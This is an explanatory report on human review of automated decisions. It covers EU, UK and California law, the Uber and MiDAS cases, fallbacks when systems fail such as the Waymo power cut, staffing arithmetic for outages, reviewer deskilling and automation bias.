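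In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The revised article would list the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are lawful, and would make clear that a company may use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Both changes would weaken the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The article does not appear to have changed so far. In mid-October 2026 Rijo still described the existing wording as the law, and wrote only that the Commission had "tried to change" the authorities' reading.

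### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, mainly for breaching Article 22. According to a summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software had suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

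The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). On those facts, Uber had no reviewer, so the decision gives little guidance on how thorough a reviewer must be. The case would have been harder to decide if a manager had spent ten seconds on each account.

Uber disputes the facts and has appealed. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, Sterling writes that the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them. Uber called the fine disproportionate, saying few drivers were affected, and noted that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years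 and everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the software affected.

Uber defended itself partly by arguing, in effect, that review afterwards was good enough. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, answered that point when she said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." Someone who lives on each week's fares may not be able to wait for even a quick review. But a company that suspects a driver of fraud has a reason to act at once, because passengers may lose money while it waits for a person to look. How urgent this is depends on what the company suspects. Sterling reports that Uber's systems looked for unnecessary detours and for trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. Neither seems so dangerous that a manager couldn't check the record first. Low ratings are even less urgent, since they build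 up over many trips.

### The UK's move to review on request

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that these articles permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. While the law was still a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described three safeguards that the final Act kept. People must be able to make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision.

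For most decisions, the UK now requires human review on request, where it previously required human judgement beforehand by default. A company that suspended drivers automatically could probably comply if it told them promptly and gave them quick access to a person who could lift the suspension. The change matters less to a lender that relied on the contract exception, because its customers already had to ask for a review under the old rules.

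Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the Act had "decimated" protections against automated decisions. That is too strong for people who know and use their rights, since they can still reach a person, but it is closer to the truth for people who never ask to.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the subject in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick quotes its view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee argued that a reviewer should have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Colorado's definition covers the information but not the independence. The harms the committee had heard about included workers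 being flagged for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments. Ministers could adopt the committee's test for a reviewer sooner than its other proposals, because the 2025 Act already lets them make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

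### California's duty to corroborate a dismissal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must first direct a person to corroborate the decision by finding support for it. If the person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

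Under that last rule, a California employer cannot rely on an output that the reviewer is unable to corroborate, though it may still dismiss the employee on other grounds. In Colorado, a decision can stand even if the review ends in doubt. SB 947 does not, however, require the reviewer to have any training or give the employee a right to a second review. Apart from the corroboration itself, her rights are to an explanation. She receives a notice that a person has corroborated the output and a contact for further information, and she has the right to a description of her own data that the system used.

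The main weakness is that the reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" as corroboration, where ADS means automated decision system. The other permitted evidence is personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses, but the reviewer doesn't have to use any of it. An earlier version of the bill was stricter. *SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a duty to carry out an "independent investigation", a phrase the legislature dropped before it passed the bill.

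When a reviewer has only the data the software used, her chance of catching its mistakes depends on the kind of data. The committee's analysis mentions a company whose cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage would see the other car. She would be much less likely to notice what the software missed if she had only a table of numbers.

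In April 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The company replied that supervisors could override the process, and it denied dismissing anyone automatically.

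If the lawyer's account was right, SB 947 would forbid the practice in California, because the employer would be relying solely on the system. If Amazon's reply was right, supervisors could override the system, but that does not mean they had to review its decisions. SB 947 would require someone to corroborate every dismissal that rested mainly on the productivity figures. If a worker or the state showed that an automated system contributed to a dismissal, the employer would have to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. In 2019 outsiders had only the two conflicting accounts, but after July 2027 an employer in the same position would need records to prove this.

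Records would not necessarily save the worker's job. If her scanner failed for two hours, the log would show two hours without a scan. A supervisor who checked the log would find the same gap that led the software to recommend dismissal, and could truthfully say that the data support the recommendation. The supervisor would learn about the broken scanner only by asking the worker or the repair desk, which SB 947 permits but doesn't require. Corroboration also doesn't test the quota itself. The bill's supporters told the committee that speed quotas in Amazon's warehouses had forced people to skip bathroom breaks. A worker who missed the quota because she took her breaks would have no remedy under the corroboration rule, since her record would be accurate.

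The same supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of managers, let it make final decisions without human input. An employment website ran the survey and campaigners cited it, so it is weak evidence of how often software dismisses people by itself.

Business groups objected that the bill would burden even small employers and lead to costly lawsuits over low-risk tools. The legislature narrowed it in several ways. The June version covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts, but the final law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees. (The word "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight.) The law therefore does not cover ride-hailing drivers who work as contractors, although suspensions of ride-hailing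 drivers in Europe led to the Uber fine. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents.

### Before or after: a worked example

The choice between review beforehand and review on request depends partly on arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency's software refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 800 of them wrongly.

The agency could have staff review every refusal before it takes effect. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 3,333 hours, or roughly two full-time posts. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 480.

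Or it could review only the refusals that people appeal. If 10% of the people wrongly refused appeal (80 people), along with 5% of the 9,200 rightly refused (460), staff would conduct 540 reviews. Each would take an hour, because the reviewer reads what the claimant has sent in and may phone her. The extra care would help staff correct 75% of the 80 errors, or 60.

| | Review beforehand | Review on request |
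|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 10,000 | 540 |
| Staff hours | 3,333 | 540 |
| Wrong refusals that reach a reviewer | 800 | 80 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 480 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 320 | 740 |
| Hours per correction | 6.9 | 9 |

The low appeal rate accounts for nearly all of the gap between 480 and 60. Better appeal reviewers would hardly help, because they would correct only 80 errors even if they caught every one that reached them. For appeals to match review beforehand, 80% of the people wrongly refused (640 of 800) would have to appeal. The agency could raise the rate with clearer letters and a simpler form, but 80% is a lot to expect from people who may be ill, busy or convinced that the computer is right.

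The other important assumption is that reviewers catch 60% of errors when they spend 20 minutes on every refusal. That rate is easy to doubt, because 92 of every 100 refusals here are correct, and a reviewer who has agreed with the software all morning may stop reading closely. Review beforehand corrects more errors than appeals do as long as the catch rate stays above 7.5%, but it takes more hours per correction if the rate falls below about 46%.

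Appeals would also take fewer staff hours per correction than review beforehand if slightly more people used them. If 14% of those wrongly refused appealed instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, each correction would take a little under seven hours, about the same as review beforehand. An agency with a fixed number of staff hours might then prefer appeals, even though they would still leave about 700 people wrongly refused.

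Review beforehand corrects eight times as many errors whatever share of the refusals is wrong. But if the software made only 100 mistakes instead of 800, each correction would take about 56 hours of staff time, and the agency might do better to spend the money on improving the software or telling people how to appeal.

The example leaves out mistaken reversals and waiting time. Reviewers can also reverse correct refusals, and if they reversed 2% of them, review beforehand would add 184 mistaken payments. Review beforehand also makes all 10,000 people wait a little longer for an answer, while the 60 who succeed on appeal have already gone without the benefit, perhaps for months.

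An agency can use different methods for different cases. Suppose the software can identify its 2,000 least certain refusals, and half of the errors are among them. Reviewing only those beforehand would take 667 hours and, at the same 60% catch rate, correct 240 errors, or less than three hours per correction. The other 400 wrong refusals would depend on appeals, which would correct 30 of them at the original rates.

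## Fallbacks for when the system fails

Reviews and appeals are designed for software that is running and gets most cases right. A fallback takes over when that is no longer true. An organisation may need one because the system got a single case wrong, the whole system went down, or staff found a fault and switched it off. Preparing for one of these events doesn't prepare it for the others. For example, an election clerk may have time to get one voter's rejected ballot counted, but not to check a whole county's ballots by hand that evening.

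### Errors, outages and switch-offs

When the system makes an error in one case, it still works for everyone else, so one person can usually take over that case. For example, the White House counted at least 24 states whose laws let voters correct a postal ballot if signature-matching software wrongly flags it and an election official's review doesn't settle the matter. Officials contact the voter, who confirms her identity or supplies a new signature.

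The White House included voting among its time-critical systems, whose errors do harm before an ordinary review could finish, because a voter has to act before the deadline. Its other examples were building access, critical parts of healthcare, and systems that can withhold wages. It wanted all of these to have a fallback that is available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs.

The White House asked organisations that change a result to also enter the new decision in every component of the system, reverse the consequences of the old one and guard against a repeat. For example, a clerk who restores a claimant's benefit must also cancel any debt the wrong decision created, or another program may keep deducting it from the claimant's payments.

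In an outage, people get no answer rather than a wrong one. If the fault is in a machine or a data centre, a second copy of the system can take over within seconds. Otherwise the organisation needs a simpler program or staff with paper forms. How quickly this fallback must start depends on what people are waiting for. A locked door needs it within minutes, while a routine change of address can perhaps wait a few days. Earlier decisions can normally stand, since an outage gives no reason to doubt them, but staff have to check any cases that were in progress when the system stopped. It may have recorded a payment without sending it, or sent one without recording it.

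When an organisation deliberately switches off a faulty system, it has some control over timing and can prepare a replacement first, unless the fault is doing serious harm. An identical backup is useless because it has the same fault. If an update introduced the fault, the organisation may be able to return to the previous version. Otherwise, people or simple rules have to take over.

When a system is switched off because of a fault, its past decisions may also be wrong. In the earlier example of the faulty address file, the benefits office must identify everyone whose claim relied on that file, reopen those claims and pay what it owes. It can do this only if it kept a record of the data and software version used for each decision. It should also stop enforcing the doubtful decisions while it checks them, particularly where it is recovering money.

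### When no person takes over

The fallback can be a person or the automated system itself. J3016, the driving automation standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, distinguishes the two in its six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human driver does part of the driving or supervises all of it. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, typically by stopping somewhere reasonably safe. A level 5 system can do the same wherever a human could drive.

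How well a level 3 fallback works depends on how ready the driver is to take over. A driver who has been reading her email needs time to look up and understand the road, and there may not be enough. Level 4 removes this dependence, but a passenger whose car stops mid-journey still needs someone to collect her.

Other automated systems can have safe states. If a benefits system loses its connection to the income records, it could hold all new refusals and keep paying existing claimants at their last known rate. No clerk would need to act immediately, so the agency would have time to bring people in.

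Whether a fallback state is safe can depend on how many systems enter it at once. Stopping may be the right response for one malfunctioning car on a quiet street, but it is hazardous when a hundred cars do it in live traffic. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Police reported no injuries, but there were minor collisions, and some passengers were stranded on an expressway.

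### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. This caused a related problem for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars there have no driver to take over.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may proceed, a check Waymo introduced as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting on already congested streets.

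The remote workers could not drive the cars away. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes their job as responding to requests with information or advice, which the driving software can accept or reject.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual volume and answers slowed. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager later told city supervisors the company had not cancelled trips at once because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations.

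Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates how often the fallback failed. But the 96% is not very reassuring either, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away counts as a success. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transportation authority. Staff had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances. (The summary also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which confuses stops with cars.)

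*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, whereas the city had documented at least four.

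The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars already on the street still had to get off the road. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that its records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars and that it could not easily separate that effect from the power cut's.

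Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right about the shortage of help, but Waymo had also chosen when its software should ask for help, and part of its remedy was to change the software. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage.

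In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though the ratio may have been different on the night of the power cut. That can be plenty when cars need help rarely and at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need help in the same hour. Waymo said that the surge also delayed its hotline, so the fallbacks for cars in difficulty and for people obstructed by them failed together.

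More remote workers might not have been enough. A post at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before they could free the next. Remote help that treats each car separately is badly suited to that. SFMTA asked state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. A March 2026 report from Senator Markey's office argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

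### Stop buttons and backup plans

The EU's AI Act has two articles on failure in high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it can override an output and can also interrupt the whole system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The stop button is for faults in the whole system, since an override only deals with an error in one case. The safe state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous, as the robotaxis showed.

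Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its environment. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup plan is one way to comply but is not required in every case. A developer could argue that its system is resilient enough without one, though that would be hard to argue if an outage left people without medicine or money.

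Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, covers similar ground. Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have mechanisms for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who understand that they are responsible for doing so. This complements Article 14's stop button, which is of little use if nobody on duty has permission to press it. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems, such as an outage at an agency's software supplier. Under Measure 2.6, organisations should show that a system can fail safely, particularly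 when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge.

These provisions mostly concern the system. A benefits agency could have a stop button, a trained person to press it and a tested shutdown procedure, and still leave claimants without the service for two weeks. Item (f) would also require arrangements for those claimants.

### Stopping an AI agent halfway

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, such as email, databases and payment systems. Stopping one partway through can leave someone worse off than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving a family from one housing benefit to another. If a supervisor stops it after it has closed the old claim and cancelled the payment to the landlord, but before it has opened the new claim, the family is left without housing benefit even though the stop button worked correctly.

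The supervisor therefore needs a record of the completed steps and a way to undo them. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database operation into steps and pairing each with a compensating step that reverses its effect. If the operation stops early, the database runs the compensating steps in reverse order. For the family, this would mean restoring the landlord's payment and then reopening the old claim.

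Some steps can't be fully reversed. An agency can refund money it took by mistake, but the claimant may already have paid an overdraft fee. If it emails a landlord that his tenant has lost her benefit, it can only send a correction. Designers can reduce the damage by putting such steps last and having a person approve them. They can also order steps so that an interruption does less harm. If the agent opened the new claim before it closed the old one, an interruption would leave the family with two claims for a while, which is much easier to fix than having none.

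The undo procedure also has to work without the agent, because the supervisor may have stopped the agent for behaving badly. A separate program or a clerk can run the compensating steps. A clerk is the better choice if the situation may have changed in the meantime, for example because the landlord has already served notice. Sorting out one family's case is manageable, but if the agency stops an agent in the middle of 500 cases, it needs enough clerks to sort them all out.

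### Staffing an outage

Suppose an agency's software handles 20,000 cases a day and escalates 5% of them to staff, who spend 12 minutes on each. Those 1,000 cases take 200 hours, which requires about 29 people working seven hours a day. If the software goes down, staff have to handle all 20,000 cases. At 12 minutes each, that takes 4,000 hours and requires about 571 people, twenty times the usual team.

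During an outage, a case may take more or less than twelve minutes. Ordinary cases are simpler than those the software escalates, but clerks have to look up information that the software would have gathered. Even at six minutes a case, the agency would need about 286 people.

An agency is unlikely to keep more than 500 people in reserve for the few days a year when its system fails, so it has to reduce or delay the work. To compare the options, suppose that 2,000 of the day's cases are urgent and another 4,000 would cut or end a payment someone already receives.

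| Response on the day of the outage | Cases handled by people | Staff hours | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle everything | 20,000 | 4,000 | 571 |
| Postpone cuts and terminations | 16,000 | 3,200 | 457 |
| Handle urgent cases only | 2,000 | 400 | 57 |
| Keep the usual team and queue the rest | 1,015 | 203 | 29 |

Queuing cases until the software returns is the cheapest response and works for short outages, but the queue can last much longer than the outage. After a one-day outage, the usual team would have nearly 19,000 cases waiting. The software could process them quickly once it returned, but it would escalate about 950 to staff, adding 190 hours of work. The team of 29 has 203 hours a day and needs 200 for new cases, so it would take more than 60 working days to catch up. With three more people, it would take about eight. An agency that has cut its staff to exactly the number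 it needs on a normal day therefore has no practical way to clear the backlog.

Triage gets help first to people who can't wait, such as a claimant facing eviction, but identifying them takes time. If clerks spent one minute sorting each of the 20,000 cases, they would need 333 hours, more than the usual team has. The agency needs a quicker rule that works without the failed software, such as sorting by type of claim or by a box on the form. It can also invite people with urgent cases to ring, but then it needs enough staff to avoid leaving callers on hold, as happened to dispatchers who rang Waymo.

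Handling the urgent cases would take 57 people, or 28 more than usual. An agency could plausibly borrow the extra 28 from other departments, but only if they had training and access to the records before the outage.

Suspending adverse decisions protects people but saves little work. Postponing the 4,000 cuts and terminations would keep those claimants' payments going but still leave 3,200 hours of work. It also wouldn't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue and may find a long delay much like a refusal. The agency could pay them a provisional amount and check their claims later, but some of that money would go to people who don't qualify, and recovering it could cause hardship. Some adverse decisions also can't safely wait until the system is restored, such as a licensing authority's decision to suspend a dangerous driver.

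For a one-day outage, the agency in this example would do best to combine these responses. It could postpone the cuts, bring in 28 extra people for the urgent cases and queue the other 14,000. But if the outage lasted ten working days, the queue would reach 140,000. The agency should decide in advance how long people will wait before it starts making provisional payments, because nobody will want to take responsibility for that decision during an outage.

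### Whether people keep the skill

The reserve staff must also still be able to do the work. The best-known evidence that people may lose skills when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was on only on some dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

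The study compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so its size is very uncertain. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

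The study was not randomised, however, and more than the use of AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the small number of doctors, the use of only one AI product and the lack of data on how long doctors spent looking.

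In the study's second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. Randomised trials generally find that this kind of AI raises detection. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up the difference. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards loss of skill, and suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the six-point fall was not a loss of skill.

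Later studies have not confirmed the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often examinations found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was no real improvement on the first phase once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors did not lose skill or keep their gains, although some of them did so few examinations in the last phase that the study could have missed a modest effect.

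Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once the AI is gone. That is encouraging for an organisation that retires a system, but less so for an outage, when staff suddenly have to work without software they have been relying on. The Polish conditions are closer to those of an outage.

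Evidence from a Japanese hospital is more reassuring on this point, because only half of its examination units had AI during the study. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues warn that, over three years, doctors' ordinary learning could hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, seems right to call the studies of skill loss "inconsistent".

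In all three countries the doctors continued to examine every patient themselves, and the AI only pointed things out. The clerks in the staffing example get much less practice, because the software decides 95% of cases without them and the cases they do see are unusual. In an outage, most of their work would be ordinary claims, which they may not have processed for years and new recruits may never have processed. The colonoscopy studies don't cover anyone in that position. Keeping such staff in practice is also a separate task from having enough of them.

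## Whether human reviewers correct automated errors

Having enough skilled staff helps people only if those staff find and correct the software's mistakes. The main practical argument for human consideration assumes that they do, which depends on five premises: (1) the system makes errors that a person could recognise, (2) those errors reach a person, (3) that person disagrees with the system when she should, (4) her correction takes effect, and (5) the errors she corrects outweigh the new ones she introduces. The evidence is much better for some of these premises than for others.

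### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides strong evidence that automated systems make errors a person could recognise. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud and impose penalties, often with no staff involved. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state settled for $20 million in October 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes their complaint that the state had wrongly seized pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process.

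Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the cases of people who had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases that MiDAS had flagged and then referred to an investigator. Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 of the 63,000 findings, or 70%. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) gave a higher interim figure, with 93% of 22,427 cases overturned.

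These figures measure mistaken findings of fraud, not of overpayment. In most of the reversals, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The state could still ask for the money back, but it had no grounds for a fraud penalty. A human reviewer can often find out what claimants intended by talking to them.

Other reversals came from the way the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the agency spread them evenly over every week of the quarter. Suppose a carpenter earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the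 reversals in cases with staff involvement to this averaging, when the agency had reviewed about half of those cases. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

Reviewers could therefore recognise the errors, but often only with information from outside the file, such as weekly wage records or the claimant's own account. They also needed the freedom to question office policy, because averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who followed that practice would have repeated the computer's mistake. These obstacles help explain why so many findings were wrong even after an investigator had worked on the case. The lower reversal rate in those cases may mean that investigators had already removed some errors, or only that MiDAS sent them a different kind of case.

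Reviewers cannot detect some errors by examining individual cases. If a lender's model refuses an applicant because it predicts that she won't repay, a reviewer can spot a misread payslip but can't tell from her file whether she would have repaid. Lenders can only find out that the predictions are poor by testing them across many borrowers.

### How few people appeal

Most people whom MiDAS accused of fraud never appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals, about 7% of the total. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

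In Michigan, not appealing a fraud finding didn't mean that a person accepted it was right. Open Minds reports that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. When the agency re-examined the computer-only findings that nobody had appealed, it upheld just 15%.

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its members often need their insurer's approval before treatment. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the largest insurers' decisions in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, they denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. The overturn rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance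 marketplace.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that people appealed 11.5% of 4.1 million denials in 2024, and that insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. The 11.5% figure is the latest available, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025. The fall in the overturn rate from 80.7% to 67% in 2025 may not be a real change, because the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

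These figures cover denials made by both software and people, so they are evidence about appeals, not about automated errors. A denial may also be overturned only because the doctor supplied a document left out the first time. Still, the figures give an idea of scale. Appeals in 2024 reversed roughly 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. If only a fifth of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed on appeal, that is about 725,000, nearly twice the number that appeals did reverse.

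Appeal rates also vary by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Patients' willingness to complain is unlikely to vary that much, so the insurers' letters and procedures may explain part of the gap.

An organisation can avoid relying on appeals by having staff check every case, as the Superior Court of Los Angeles does with debt claims. Only 6% of the people sued there respond. When someone does not, the creditor can ask the court for a ruling on that basis, called a default judgment. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award. Human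 reviewers had checked the creditors' paperwork in every case, with no software involved.

### Automation bias

Besides lacking time, reviewers may let software errors through because of automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two forms of this bias. A reviewer may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, partly because organisations usually adopt software because it performs better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Spotting those mistakes can be harder than deciding the case from scratch.

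Even very experienced reviewers can be much less accurate when an automated suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

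The experiment probably overstates the harm, because part of the gap comes from correct suggestions raising the readers' scores. The AI was also simulated, and it erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the readers were specialists looking at the original images, and even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A benefits clerk who sees only a summary on a screen has less information for spotting an error.

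Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. In his view, the usual elements of meaningful review, such as the authority to override, an understanding of the system and attention to all the evidence, either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve. In one of his examples, London police officers judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

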